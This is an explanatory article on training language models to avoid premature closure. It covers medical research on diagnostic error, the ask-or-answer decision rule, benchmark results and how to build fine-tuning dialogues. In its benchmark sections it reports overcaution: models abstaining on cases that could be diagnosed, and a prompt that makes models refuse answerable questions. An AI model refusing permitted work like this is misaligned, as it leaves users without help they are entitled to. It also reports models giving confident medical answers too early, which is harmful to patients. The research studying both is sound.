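# Training language models to keep hypotheses open and seek evidence before answering

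## What premature closure is and how fine-tuning could change it

Premature closure means committing to a conclusion before the available information supports it. The term comes from medicine, where it describes a doctor settling on a diagnosis too early. Researchers now also apply it to language models, which often pick one explanation and state it firmly when the user's message is consistent with several. One way to change this behavior is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples.

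Suppose a user writes that her car won't start on a cold morning and asks what is wrong. The model might reply that the battery is dead, explain what cold does to batteries, and tell her to buy a new one. Or it might name three common causes (a weak battery, a failing starter motor, and a fault in the fuel or ignition system) and ask what she hears when she turns the key. Rapid clicking would suggest the battery, a single clunk with the lights still bright would suggest the starter, and an engine that turns over at its usual speed without catching would suggest fuel or ignition. If she replies that the engine turns over normally, the model can tell her that the battery and starter are probably fine, that fuel or ignition is the likeliest cause, and what to check first.

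The blunt reply might have been right, since batteries do fail on cold mornings. It was premature because nothing in her message ruled out the other causes, and one short question would have done much to rule them out. The patient version also ends in an answer. A model that kept asking after she had described the sound would be over-asking, which means asking questions when the available information already supports an answer.

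### From the clinic to the chatbot

The phrase "premature closure" was in use by 1985, when Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini, in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, gave doctors and medical students three case abstracts and asked for a complete list of each patient's problems. In *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986) audited real case records and counted premature closure among four recurring errors in diagnostic reasoning. They noticed that other physicians accepted the unjustified conclusions without question.

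*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) defines premature closure as the failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis, and later papers still repeat this wording. Graber and colleagues ranked it the most common single cause in a hundred cases of diagnostic error. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) defines it slightly differently, as accepting a diagnosis before fully verifying it. A doctor who keeps the alternatives in mind but acts on the favoured diagnosis without ordering a test to verify it can meet the second definition without meeting the first.

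Premature closure was a problem in diagnostic programs well before there were chatbots. A program for sequential diagnosis picks one test at a time and has to decide when to stop. Many such programs stopped once the probability of the leading hypothesis passed a fixed threshold. McSherry (1997), in *Avoiding premature closure in sequential diagnosis*, argued that this rule is unreliable because further tests can lower the probability again. McSherry proposed calculating the lowest probability that the remaining tests could produce, and stopping only when that lower bound is high enough or when more testing would make little difference. For example, another test is hard to justify if the leading hypothesis is at 72% and the remaining evidence can only move it between 65% and 75%. A chatbot usually cannot compute such bounds because it seldom has a finite list of remaining tests. But the principle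 still applies that a conclusion is premature if easily obtained evidence could overturn it.

Many medical researchers list premature closure among the cognitive biases, but Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, regard it as a consequence of a doctor's confidence in an early, misleading hypothesis. They see the root cause as missing knowledge, particularly of the findings that distinguish similar diseases. But inadequate knowledge was uncommon in the hundred cases studied by Graber, Franklin and Gordon. The dispute matters for training because a model that does not know what a failing starter sounds like will gain little from a habit of asking questions if it cannot tell which question to ask.

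*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure in language models as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty, which means giving an answer, a recommendation or clinical guidance when it would be safer to clarify, abstain, escalate or refuse. This definition describes a reply, whereas the medical definitions describe a reasoning process. It is also broad. In one test case, the model is told to write discharge notes for a child with strong signs of appendicitis. A model that complies disregards ample evidence, which is dangerous but hardly a case of concluding too soon.

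### Three faults that can occur apart

The blunt reply in the car example has three faults. Training that fixes one may not fix the others, so developers need to distinguish them.

A model may consider only one hypothesis and still ask questions. If a car won't start, for example, it may ask how old the battery is, but whatever the user answers, it doesn't examine the starter or the fuel system. It may even hedge by writing that the battery "might" be the problem.

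A model can keep every hypothesis open and still fail to seek evidence, which means asking for or looking up information that would tell the hypotheses apart. In this case, the model lists all three causes, gives instructions for each, and leaves the user to do the diagnosis herself.

A model can also state a weak conclusion with too much authority. For example, it weighs the causes and asks about the sound, the user replies that it "sort of clicks", and the model announces that the starter motor has failed. This is a form of epistemic overreach, which means claiming more than the evidence supports, or claiming it more firmly.

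Medicine makes a similar distinction. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* uses a taxonomy from Graber, Franklin and Gordon that separates faulty data gathering from faulty synthesis of the data already in hand. But the two faults contribute to each other. In a randomised simulator trial, *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, clinicians who received a diagnosis in advance asked fewer history-taking questions, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, and rarely probed it.

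The wording of a diagnosis can itself cause harm, as a case in Newman-Toker's commentary shows. A 44-year-old man had masses in his brain, and a biopsy pointed to vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors made that their provisional diagnosis, which Newman-Toker considers reasonable. Over the following months, they stopped writing "provisional" in the notes and stopped thinking of the diagnosis that way. Scans showed the masses growing, but nobody reconsidered the diagnosis until a repeat biopsy found an aggressive brain tumour. Newman-Toker suggests attaching a level of certainty, such as a percentage, to every diagnosis so that doctors don't lose track of the doubt.

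Attachment to a single hypothesis is the hardest of the three faults to detect from outside. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, which may mention rival explanations. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut such reasoning short at intermediate points and forced an answer. With one small model, the answer never changed in about two thirds of queries. This makes a long list of alternatives weak evidence that the model could have chosen any of them, though it doesn't prove that the model ignored them, since an answer can also stay the same through a fair comparison.

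### Where a chat model gets its defaults

A chat model learns its habits in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. After each wrong prediction, training slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't consistently behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions of the same sort.

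Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a language model how to respond. Developers assemble example conversations and train the model to reproduce the assistant's replies, predicting one token at a time as in pretraining. If the assistant in those examples nearly always answers at once, the model learns to do the same.

In preference training, the next stage, raters (people or other models) compare two replies to the same conversation and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores a reply to a conversation. Training raises the scores of replies that raters preferred and lowers the scores of those they rejected. The chat model then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely.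 Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. With both methods, the model can learn only what the raters' choices reflect.

Those choices probably count against asking. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, set out the reason as a difference between two objectives. Write $\theta$ for what the user actually wants, $q$ for the question she types, $a$ for a reply and $U$ for its usefulness. RLHF as usually practised looks for the behaviour that maximises the average of

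$$U(\theta, q, a),$$

the usefulness of one reply to one question. The user is better served by a model that maximises the average of

$$U(\theta, q, [a, o]^*, a),$$

where the bracket holds any number of earlier replies $a$ and the user's responses $o$ to them. A clarifying question earns nearly all its value in that bracket.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the battery is at fault in 60% of such cases, a correct diagnosis is worth 1, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. Blaming the battery at once is worth 0.6 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 if the user's answer identifies the fault, but the whole gain comes on the next turn. A rater who sees only the first exchange therefore compares 0.6 with −0.1 and sensibly chooses the immediate diagnosis.

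Herlihy and colleagues add that raters are not the users. Raters have to guess what somebody else wanted, and they tend to like long, detailed replies that they don't have to act on. The paper acknowledges that all this is conjecture about the cause. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) offers some support. It found questions in about 14% of the preferred replies in a synthetic preference dataset, against 18% of the rejected ones. It also trained a model in stages and measured how well the model's questions and acknowledgements matched the places where people used them. SFT made no clear difference, and DPO made the match worse. The datasets date from 2023, and later ones may be less biased against questions.

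The resulting default is called a conversational prior, meaning a model's tendency to answer, ask or hedge when nothing in the prompt tells it which to do. In probability, a prior is the expectation held before any evidence comes in. The 2024 paper treats a reply as the product of two steps, in which the model draws a strategy and then writes words that carry it out. The main strategies are to refuse, to respond directly, to hedge with many conditional answers, to clarify with at most three questions, and to interrogate with more than three. A model's conversational prior is how often it uses each. The two steps describe the output and need not correspond to anything inside the network. "Miscalibrated", in the paper's title, means that the mix of strategies serves users badly. This differs from the ordinary sense of calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches how often the statements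 prove correct.

### Requesting the behaviour or training it

The simplest remedy is to ask for the behaviour in a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights. The instruction works only while it is present, and the other text the model is processing can weaken its effect. Handler and colleagues found that a prompt of this kind reduced premature closure in every model they tried but did not eliminate it, and they call for changes to training objectives.

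Prompting has also had mixed results in getting models to ask questions at the right time. When Shaikh and colleagues told a model to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, it asked far more of them but was little better at choosing when to ask. Herlihy and colleagues got better results by telling GPT-4 to ask only about important factors the user had left out. It then asked many questions when the request was vague and answered directly when it was complete. Their setting was easier, because they used recommendation requests with a few known constraints, while Shaikh and colleagues used emotional-support conversations, where even people agree only moderately about when to ask. Still, GPT-4's success shows that it could already recognise a vague request and write a clarifying question, though it rarely did so unprompted. Fine-tuning is more likely to change a default like this than to supply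 a missing ability.

Training changes the model's weights so that it asks questions by default, without being told to. This helps users who do not realise they have left something out and so would not think to write the instruction. Developers can train the model on curated dialogues, which are conversations written, selected or edited to show the behaviour. They can also train on preference pairs in which the better reply is the one that claims no more than it should. A third option is to reward useful questions directly, and OpenAI (2025) has published a guide to doing this with its fine-tuning service. The drawback of all these methods is that the new default applies in every conversation, including those where the user has already said enough.

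Such experiments have become cheap to run, largely because of low-rank adapters. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix $W$ and replaces it with $W + BA$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$, which together form the adapter and hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The shared dimension, 16 here, is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. Much of the saving is in memory, because training software stores several extra values for each weight it adjusts but doesn't need them for frozen weights. The finished adapter is a small file that a developer can attach, swap or remove.

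Small fine-tuning runs of this kind can shift a model's default style. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025), of the company Restack, used adapters and a hundred examples to give a small model a conversational tone that a system prompt had not produced. Tone is easier to train, however, because the right tone is the same in every reply. Whether to ask a question depends on what the user has already said, so the training examples must include conversations in which the model should answer straight away.

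## Deciding when a model should ask and when it should answer

Training a model to ask questions by default helps only if it also learns when to stop asking. A simple rule from decision theory is to ask when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the burden of asking, and otherwise to answer. The loss is the money, time or harm to the user that results from a wrong answer. The burden of asking is mostly the user's time and patience.

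Suppose a user writes that his laptop keeps shutting down. From the message alone, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a failing battery, 0.3 to overheating and 0.2 to a software fault. A wrong repair carries a loss of 100 and a question carries a loss of 5, in whatever unit the user cares about. If the model answers now, its best choice is the battery, which is wrong half the time, so the expected loss is 50.

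The model could instead ask, "Does it happen when plugged in?" A laptop with a bad battery usually runs well on mains power, so the probability of "yes" is 0.1 if the battery is at fault and 0.9 for each of the other causes. To get the model's new beliefs, we multiply each cause's starting probability by the probability of the reply given that cause, then rescale the column so that it adds up to 1.

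| | Before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Overheating | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Software | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Expected loss of the best answer | 50 | 46 | 10 |

The two replies are equally likely, so the expected loss after asking is half of 46 plus half of 10, which is 28. Adding the 5 for the question makes 33, well below 50, so the model should ask.

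After "no", the expected loss is 10, and a further question is worth asking only if it would reduce that loss by more than 5. Suppose the model could ask whether the case feels hot just before the shutdown, and "yes" has a probability of 0.9 with overheating and 0.2 otherwise. A "yes" would lower the battery's probability to about 0.74, and a "no" would raise it to 0.95. The battery would remain the most likely cause either way, so the question would not change the repair or reduce the expected loss. The model should now give a labelled best guess, which states the most likely answer, its uncertainty, and what would change it. Here, the model would name the battery, say it is about 90% likely, and add that shutdowns on mains power would suggest another cause.

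If the user had said "yes" to the first question, the same question about heat would have reduced the expected loss from 46 to about 23. The value of a question therefore depends on what information the model already has and on whether a reply could change the advice.

This is also why reducing uncertainty is not quite the right goal. A "no" to the question about heat changes the probabilities but doesn't help someone decide what to repair. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that asks only when the value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting immediately. The paper compares this agent with a variant that maximises information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. Information gain can also serve as a training reward.

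### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

Many systems still stop asking at a fixed level of confidence, as the early diagnostic programs did. The laptop example shows that this rule also ignores how bad a wrong answer would be. If a wrong repair meant a loss of 10 instead of 100, answering at once would have an expected loss of 5. Asking first would have an expected loss of 7.8, with 2.8 from the chance of a wrong repair after the question and 5 from the question itself. The model should then name the battery immediately, although at the same 50% confidence it should ask when the loss is 100. With these probabilities, asking is worthwhile only when the loss from a wrong repair is more than about 23.

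Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make this argument against thresholds and offer a procedure that a language model can carry out as it runs, without further training. The model lists what the user might mean or need, puts a probability on each possibility, and drafts a few yes/no or multiple-choice questions. For each question it predicts the possible replies and re-estimates its probabilities as though it had received each reply. Write $b$ for the model's current beliefs, $b_y$ for its beliefs after reply $y$ to question $q$, $L$ for the expected loss of the best available answer, and $c$ for the cost of the question. The model asks if

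$$L(b) - \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,L(b_y) > c$$

for at least one question, and picks the one with the largest surplus. (Dong and colleagues write this in terms of utility gained, which is the same thing with the signs reversed.) They tried the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost, it did at least as well as the best alternative they could tune by hand, including confidence thresholds.

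*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. It may also describe people fairly well. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask clarifying questions when their best available action risks a much worse result than they could get with full information, so uncertainty matters more when a mistake would be serious.

The rule is hard to apply, partly because the probabilities come from the model. If an overconfident model assigns the battery a probability of 0.95 from the start, its expected loss is only 5, so asking a question that adds 5 to the loss cannot lower the total. The model can follow the rule perfectly and still answer too early, so training it to ask is of limited use unless its confidence is roughly right.

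How much time a question takes from other work is also uncertain. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. A question about one task takes time the person could have given to another, though the software can sometimes do other work while it waits for a reply.

The procedure of Dong and colleagues looks only one question ahead, so it can skip a question whose answer is useful only when combined with a later answer. McSherry's rule for diagnostic programs avoided this by considering all the remaining tests together.

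### From a rule to a test

Few tests of language models assign numbers to the harm from a wrong answer and the burden of asking a question. Most rely instead on a judgement about the evidence. Some researchers identify a sufficiency point, the earliest turn at which the evidence gathered supports a definite answer, and count any definite answer before it as premature. Others collect cases in which a direct answer is wrong or unsafe and count how often a model answers directly.

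These substitutes do not match the rule exactly. A strict judge might say that 90% is too low to settle on the battery, even though no available question is worth asking. When a wrong repair costs only 10, the model should answer at 50% under the rule, but hardly anyone would call that sufficient evidence. Tests of whether evidence is sufficient therefore suit high-stakes questions best, and most of these tests come from medicine.

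### How often models answer when they shouldn't

Handler and colleagues published the broadest of these measurements in May 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

In part of their study, Handler and colleagues tested models on 500 exam questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the American medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half of the questions and told the models to select the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. When the correct option was missing, the models chose a wrong one about 70% of the time.

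The rest of the study used free-form conversations. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each with scoring criteria written by physicians. Handler and colleagues took 861 questions from it. Of these, 361 lacked context that physicians thought necessary, 250 called for hedging or more information, and 250 contained enough information for a direct answer. They added 191 adversarial queries from a companion set, in which physicians had tried to push a model into an overconfident or unsafe reply. On average, the models committed prematurely on 30% of the HealthBench questions and 78% of the adversarial ones.

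The table gives the percentage of premature closure for each model, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a prompt that urged caution.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, answer removed | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA, answer removed | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
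| HealthBench | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial queries | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

The models' ranking changes from test to test, so a model's result in one format is evidently a poor predictor of its behavior in another. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was the most likely to pick a wrong option in the exams but the least likely to give in to an adversarial query.

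The exam results are also the least relevant to evidence-seeking. The case descriptions were complete, and asking the patient questions could not have restored the missing option. A model that knew the right diagnosis, didn't find it in the list and picked the nearest one made a different mistake from a model that blames the battery too soon. These items are a useful test of whether a model will decline to answer, but that is only part of keeping hypotheses open and seeking evidence.

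The average failure rate of 30% on the HealthBench questions understates the problem, because a direct answer was appropriate for 250 of the 861 questions and could not count as a failure. Over the other 611 questions, the average would be about 42%. When a question lacked context, the models failed in 19% of cases on average if it might have been urgent, and in 81% if it contained no sign of danger. Handler and colleagues conclude that models react more to explicit signs of risk than to missing information. This behaviour is partly defensible, since under the ask-or-answer rule a model should also ask fewer questions when mistakes do little harm. But physicians had judged that these questions needed more context, and a complaint that seems low-risk can turn out to be serious once the patient adds a detail.

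### The prompt that training has to beat

The cautious prompt, which Handler and colleagues call a safety prompt, added only a few sentences to the ordinary one. For the exams, the added sentences stated that the model "MUST abstain" unless it was highly confident that an option was clearly correct, and that withholding judgement is always safer than guessing. For the conversations, they instructed the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express its uncertainty clearly if it lacked the information for safe, specific advice.

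On average, it lowered wrong choices in the exams from 70% to 48%, and premature closure from 30% to 23% on HealthBench and from 78% to 65% on adversarial queries. Scores on the physicians' criteria for HealthBench also rose, mostly by one to three percentage points.

The side effects were small for most models. On exam questions that still had a correct option, the accuracy of four models fell by an average of one point. On the HealthBench questions with enough context, the share of replies that asked for clarification or urged the user to seek care stayed at 3.5%. Grok 3, the exception, had the largest drop in wrong choices but also lost accuracy on questions it could have answered. An instruction that withholding judgement is always safer does not account for the downside of not answering, and Grok 3 appears to have followed it literally.

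A system prompt takes almost no effort to write, so fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it works better than prompting. A fair comparison would test the fine-tuned model against the original model with a good prompt, on the same questions, and count both premature answers and needless caution. Handler and colleagues did not try fine-tuning, so their figures provide only the baseline.

The safety prompt is probably a weak baseline, too. For underspecified questions without signs of danger, a reply counted as premature if it answered directly without seeking clarification. Yet the safety prompt for conversations never told the model to ask a question. It was added to the ordinary prompt, which requested "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response" and so pushed the model towards answering. A prompt that told the model to ask for the one detail most likely to change its advice might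 have done considerably better.

In one of their examples, a patient described recurrent hand tremors without saying when they happened or what might have caused them. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave some interim advice, and scored 0.08 on the physicians' criteria. With the safety prompt, it mentioned the causes briefly, urged the patient to see a healthcare provider, and explained when to seek emergency care, and scored 0.75. The second reply is safer, but the improvement came from sending the patient to somebody else who would ask the questions, since the model didn't ask them itself.

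### Comparing models with psychiatrists

Testing whether a model knows when to stop asking and answer requires cases in which the evidence builds up gradually. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, Safe-Psych, based on 1,048 anonymised patient notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Each note has three to five sections, beginning with the presenting symptoms, followed by the psychiatric history, examinations and other relevant diagnoses. Two psychiatrists read every note, decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if it did, marked the earliest section at which the evidence was sufficient. A senior colleague settled disagreements about whether a note was sufficient and what the diagnosis should be.

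A model sees the first section of a case and can diagnose, request more information or abstain. If it requests information, it gets the next section regardless of what it asked for. A diagnosis ends the case. It counts as premature if the model makes it before the point at which the psychiatrists judged the information sufficient.

When the prompt told the models to provide a diagnosis, the great majority of diagnoses were premature. At the first section, in cases where the psychiatrists' labels called for more information, GPT-5.4 requested it about a quarter of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 requested it in more than half of these cases. The low rates partly reflect models following the instruction to diagnose, although the prompt also mentioned that more information might follow. But most users who want a diagnosis phrase their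 request the same way.

Presacan and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to request any missing information that could change the diagnosis, and to abstain at the end if the evidence was still insufficient. Premature diagnoses fell sharply and more diagnoses came at the right time. But many cases ended without a diagnosis, including cases that the psychiatrists thought could be diagnosed. The prompt made the models more cautious in general without teaching them to recognise when caution was necessary. Presacan and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning could teach them this.

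*TCM-DiagCommit* (2026), a benchmark in traditional Chinese medicine, contains a similar warning. When the evidence was insufficient at both of the first two stages, models committed to a diagnosis in 1.2% to 13.7% of cases at the first stage and 45.4% to 81.2% at the second. They may have been responding more to the amount of evidence than to whether it was enough for a diagnosis.

### Would waiting have helped?

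In Safe-Psych, on-time diagnoses were more accurate than premature ones. This does not prove that diagnosing early caused the errors, because the patients a model diagnoses early may differ from those it diagnoses late. A better test is to give the same model more evidence about the same patient.

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) divided 1,050 published case reports into single findings, about 26 per case, and gave models ten possible diagnoses for each case. After every finding, the model either waited for the next one or submitted a final answer. The study's sufficiency point is the earliest finding at which only one of the ten diagnoses still fits the evidence, which was on average about the 21st. The share of cases that models answered too early ranged from 15.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.1% for Qwen3-8B, a small model.

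For each case that a model had answered early, Feng and colleagues then gave the model the findings up to the sufficiency point in a new conversation, without its earlier answer, and measured the probability it gave each diagnosis. Among the cases with a wrong early answer, the correct diagnosis ranked first in 49.2% to 78.4%, depending on the model. So in about half or more of these errors, the model could recognise the right diagnosis but had answered before seeing the evidence for it.

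In the remaining errors, the model still preferred a wrong diagnosis when the evidence was sufficient, so waiting alone would not have prevented them. Medical researchers disagree over whether premature closure comes from haste or from missing knowledge. For these models, it seems to come from both, in proportions that vary by model.

A model may rank a diagnosis first without submitting it, so Feng and colleagues also reran the cases and blocked every answer before the sufficiency point. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for instance, had answered 371 cases early and got 32.6% of them right. When it had to wait, it got 62.3% right. Only 1.9% to 6.2% of cases changed from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one or none. This is strong evidence that stopping early causes errors, but it does not offer a remedy, because the sufficiency point isn't known in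 actual use.

Outside medicine, the benefit depends more on the model. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to ask for several missing facts to solve logic problems. Blocking early answers raised the share of conversations that ended with sufficient information by 9.7 points for one Qwen model and 25.7 points for another, but made no significant difference for GPT-5-mini or gpt-oss-20B.

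Longer reasoning also doesn't reliably stop models from answering too early. When Feng and colleagues let seven of the models reason before each action, all seven answered early in more than 94% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and the accuracy of its submitted answers fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Presacan and colleagues varied how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason and found only small, inconsistent changes.

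### Who decides that the evidence is sufficient?

Experts do not always agree on the sufficiency point. The two psychiatrists in Safe-Psych agreed on whether a note was sufficient in 90.4% of cases, but because most notes were sufficient, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.593, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Another statistic, less sensitive to the imbalance, was 0.874. When both psychiatrists considered a note sufficient, they chose the same section 94.1% of the time.

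They had also read the whole note before deciding which section would have been enough. Knowing how a case ends makes it easy to see the answer in its beginning. Presacan and colleagues acknowledge that this may place the sufficiency point too early, which would make the test lenient towards models that answer too soon.

Feng and colleagues kept a case only if three language models all chose the same finding as its sufficiency point. Of the 7,472 questions that reached this stage, 1,810 passed it and the later quality checks. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed a sample of 200 and rated 94% of them accurate by majority vote, though their own placements typically differed by nearly one turn. Counting answers up to two turns early as timely lowers the share of early answers from 35.3% to 21.6% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 99.1% to 96.0% for Qwen3-8B. The large differences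 between models are therefore reliable, though the exact percentages are uncertain. The selection also favours cases in which one finding clearly makes the evidence sufficient, and a user's account of a faulty laptop may never include such a finding.

Language models also do much of the scoring. Handler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges, which were also among the models tested. The two judges agreed fairly well on which responses were premature (kappa 0.685), but they could make the same mistakes. The main results rely on GPT-5.4, which gave itself the lowest rate of premature responses on HealthBench. Bias towards its own responses can't fully explain the results, because the same judge rated Claude Opus 4.7 best on the adversarial queries.

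Safe-Psych used GPT-5.4 as a judge to sort replies into diagnoses, requests and abstentions. Three of the researchers labelled 149 replies to check the judge, and found it broadly reliable but somewhat less consistent than they were. The sorting rules can matter as much as the judge. A "provisional diagnosis" counts as a diagnosis unless the reply also requests a specific missing detail, which makes the whole reply a request. A best guess marked as provisional could therefore pass or fail depending on whether it comes with such a request.

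Another limitation is that most of these tests are medical. Medicine suits such tests because wrong answers have serious consequences, professionals can say what evidence a conclusion needs, and many cases have a confirmed diagnosis to check against. But a model trained to meet medical standards might well ask too many questions about laptops or recipes. Safe-Psych and the test by Feng and colleagues also provide the same next piece of evidence whatever the model requests, so they measure when it stops gathering evidence but give no credit for a good question.

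### Scoring over-asking beside premature closure

The rate of premature closure can be misleading on its own, because a model that never answers gets a perfect score. In a later experiment by Feng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in 11.3% of cases, the lowest rate of the five models compared. But it never answered in 59.8% of cases, and it also had the lowest accuracy, 34.2%.

Safe-Psych's results can be used to estimate roughly how many unnecessary refusals a more cautious model makes for each unsupported diagnosis it avoids. When given the whole note and allowed to abstain, GPT-5.4 diagnosed 70% of the patients whose notes were insufficient and withheld a diagnosis from 14% of those whose notes were sufficient. For Mistral 3.1, the figures were 24% and 58%. About 9% of the notes were insufficient, so in 1,000 such notes Mistral would make about 41 fewer unsupported diagnoses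 than GPT-5.4 and withhold about 400 more that the evidence supported. Mistral's caution is therefore justified only if an unsupported diagnosis is at least roughly ten times as harmful as an unnecessary refusal. In psychiatry it might be, but a developer has to make that judgement openly and needs both error rates to make it. The estimate is rough because so few notes were insufficient.

Reducing one of the two errors, answering too early or not answering at all, does not have to increase the other. Feng and colleagues added a set of checks around the unmodified models. The checks look up the findings that distinguish similar diseases and use a separate model call to review the evidence before any answer is given. For Claude Opus 4.8, cases without an answer fell from 59.8% to 8.4% and accuracy rose to 85.3%, with no increase in early answers. Like a prompt, the checks avoid training, but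 they cost much more because they need a purpose-built medical reference and several model calls for each new finding.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines both errors in one score. Its benchmark uses ambiguous factual questions and product searches, where each request has several possible meanings and the user has one in mind. A conversation earns 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. The benchmark then subtracts points for every token the model writes and for faults such as irrelevant questions, questions asked after the meaning is already clear, and failing to commit before the conversation ends. The score thus applies the ask-or-answer rule to a whole conversation. The core score doesn't require a model to judge the quality of the replies, because the software has access to the intended meaning. Ta and colleagues found that models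 with similar accuracy could differ substantially in efficiency and in when they stopped.

A combined score is only as sensible as the penalties it assigns. This one penalizes the model's words but doesn't count the user's effort, so a short question that requires the user to look for a receipt gets a smaller penalty than a long one the user can answer from memory. Developers who use such a score still need to see the errors separately.

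Models can over-ask in several ways, and each needs a different correction in training. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, separately flags questions that repeat earlier ones, questions about details already in the request, and sets of questions that improve performance too little for their number. A simple count of questions would treat a useful question the same as a repeated one.

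## Building the dialogues and training the model to imitate them

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the example assistant's habits, good and bad, so most of the work goes into curating dialogues in which the assistant follows the ask-or-answer rule.

### From a situation to a finished dialogue

The writer first chooses situations where the opening message fits several explanations and an ordinary user could supply the evidence to tell them apart. A laptop that keeps shutting down is suitable, but a fault that only a voltmeter would reveal is less suitable because most users can't answer the deciding question.

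Next, the writer decides the hidden facts, which are the real fault and everything the user could report about it. In the laptop example, the battery is failing, the machine runs normally on mains power, the case stays cool, and the user doesn't know how old the battery is. Because these facts are settled in advance, the writer can't invent a reply that confirms the assistant's guess.

For each turn, the writer then lists the hypotheses that are still open and the evidence that would tell them apart. The assistant's reply should follow from this list, not from the hidden facts. A writer who knows that the battery is at fault can easily write an assistant that asks only about the battery. To guard against this, one person can play the user, with the hidden facts, while another writes the assistant's turns without them.

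A separate checker reads the dialogue one turn at a time and marks the sufficiency point before seeing the rest. This avoids the hindsight that may have affected the labels in Safe-Psych. The dialogue fails if the assistant commits before the marked turn, keeps asking after it, or asks for something the user has already said.

The last step is to remove near-duplicates and anything that also appears in the test. Twenty versions of the laptop story with different brand names teach little more than one, but they give the story twenty times the weight. If some of them end up in the test, the model can pass by remembering the others. Developers can avoid this by splitting the material by situation or topic before training. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about invented terms, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) kept two of their twenty topics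 for testing and made sure that no invented term from training appeared in the test.

### A four-turn dialogue with annotations

In the first turn, the user writes that his laptop keeps shutting down. The annotation lists a failing battery, overheating and a software fault as open hypotheses. The battery is the most likely, but at only 50%. The annotation also marks the evidence as insufficient and identifies the most useful missing fact, which is whether the shutdowns also happen on mains power.

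The assistant replies in the second turn, "Does it also happen when it's plugged in? That would help separate a worn battery from overheating or a software fault." According to the annotation, this reply treats all three causes as possible and asks one question that the user can answer from memory. It doesn't recommend a repair yet.

In the third turn, the user says no, it only happens on battery power. The annotation raises the probability of a battery fault to about 90% and marks the sufficiency point, because no remaining question is likely to change the repair.

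In the fourth turn, the assistant gives the battery as its answer and labels it a best guess. The annotation records that the assistant commits to an answer, states the remaining doubt, and asks no more questions.

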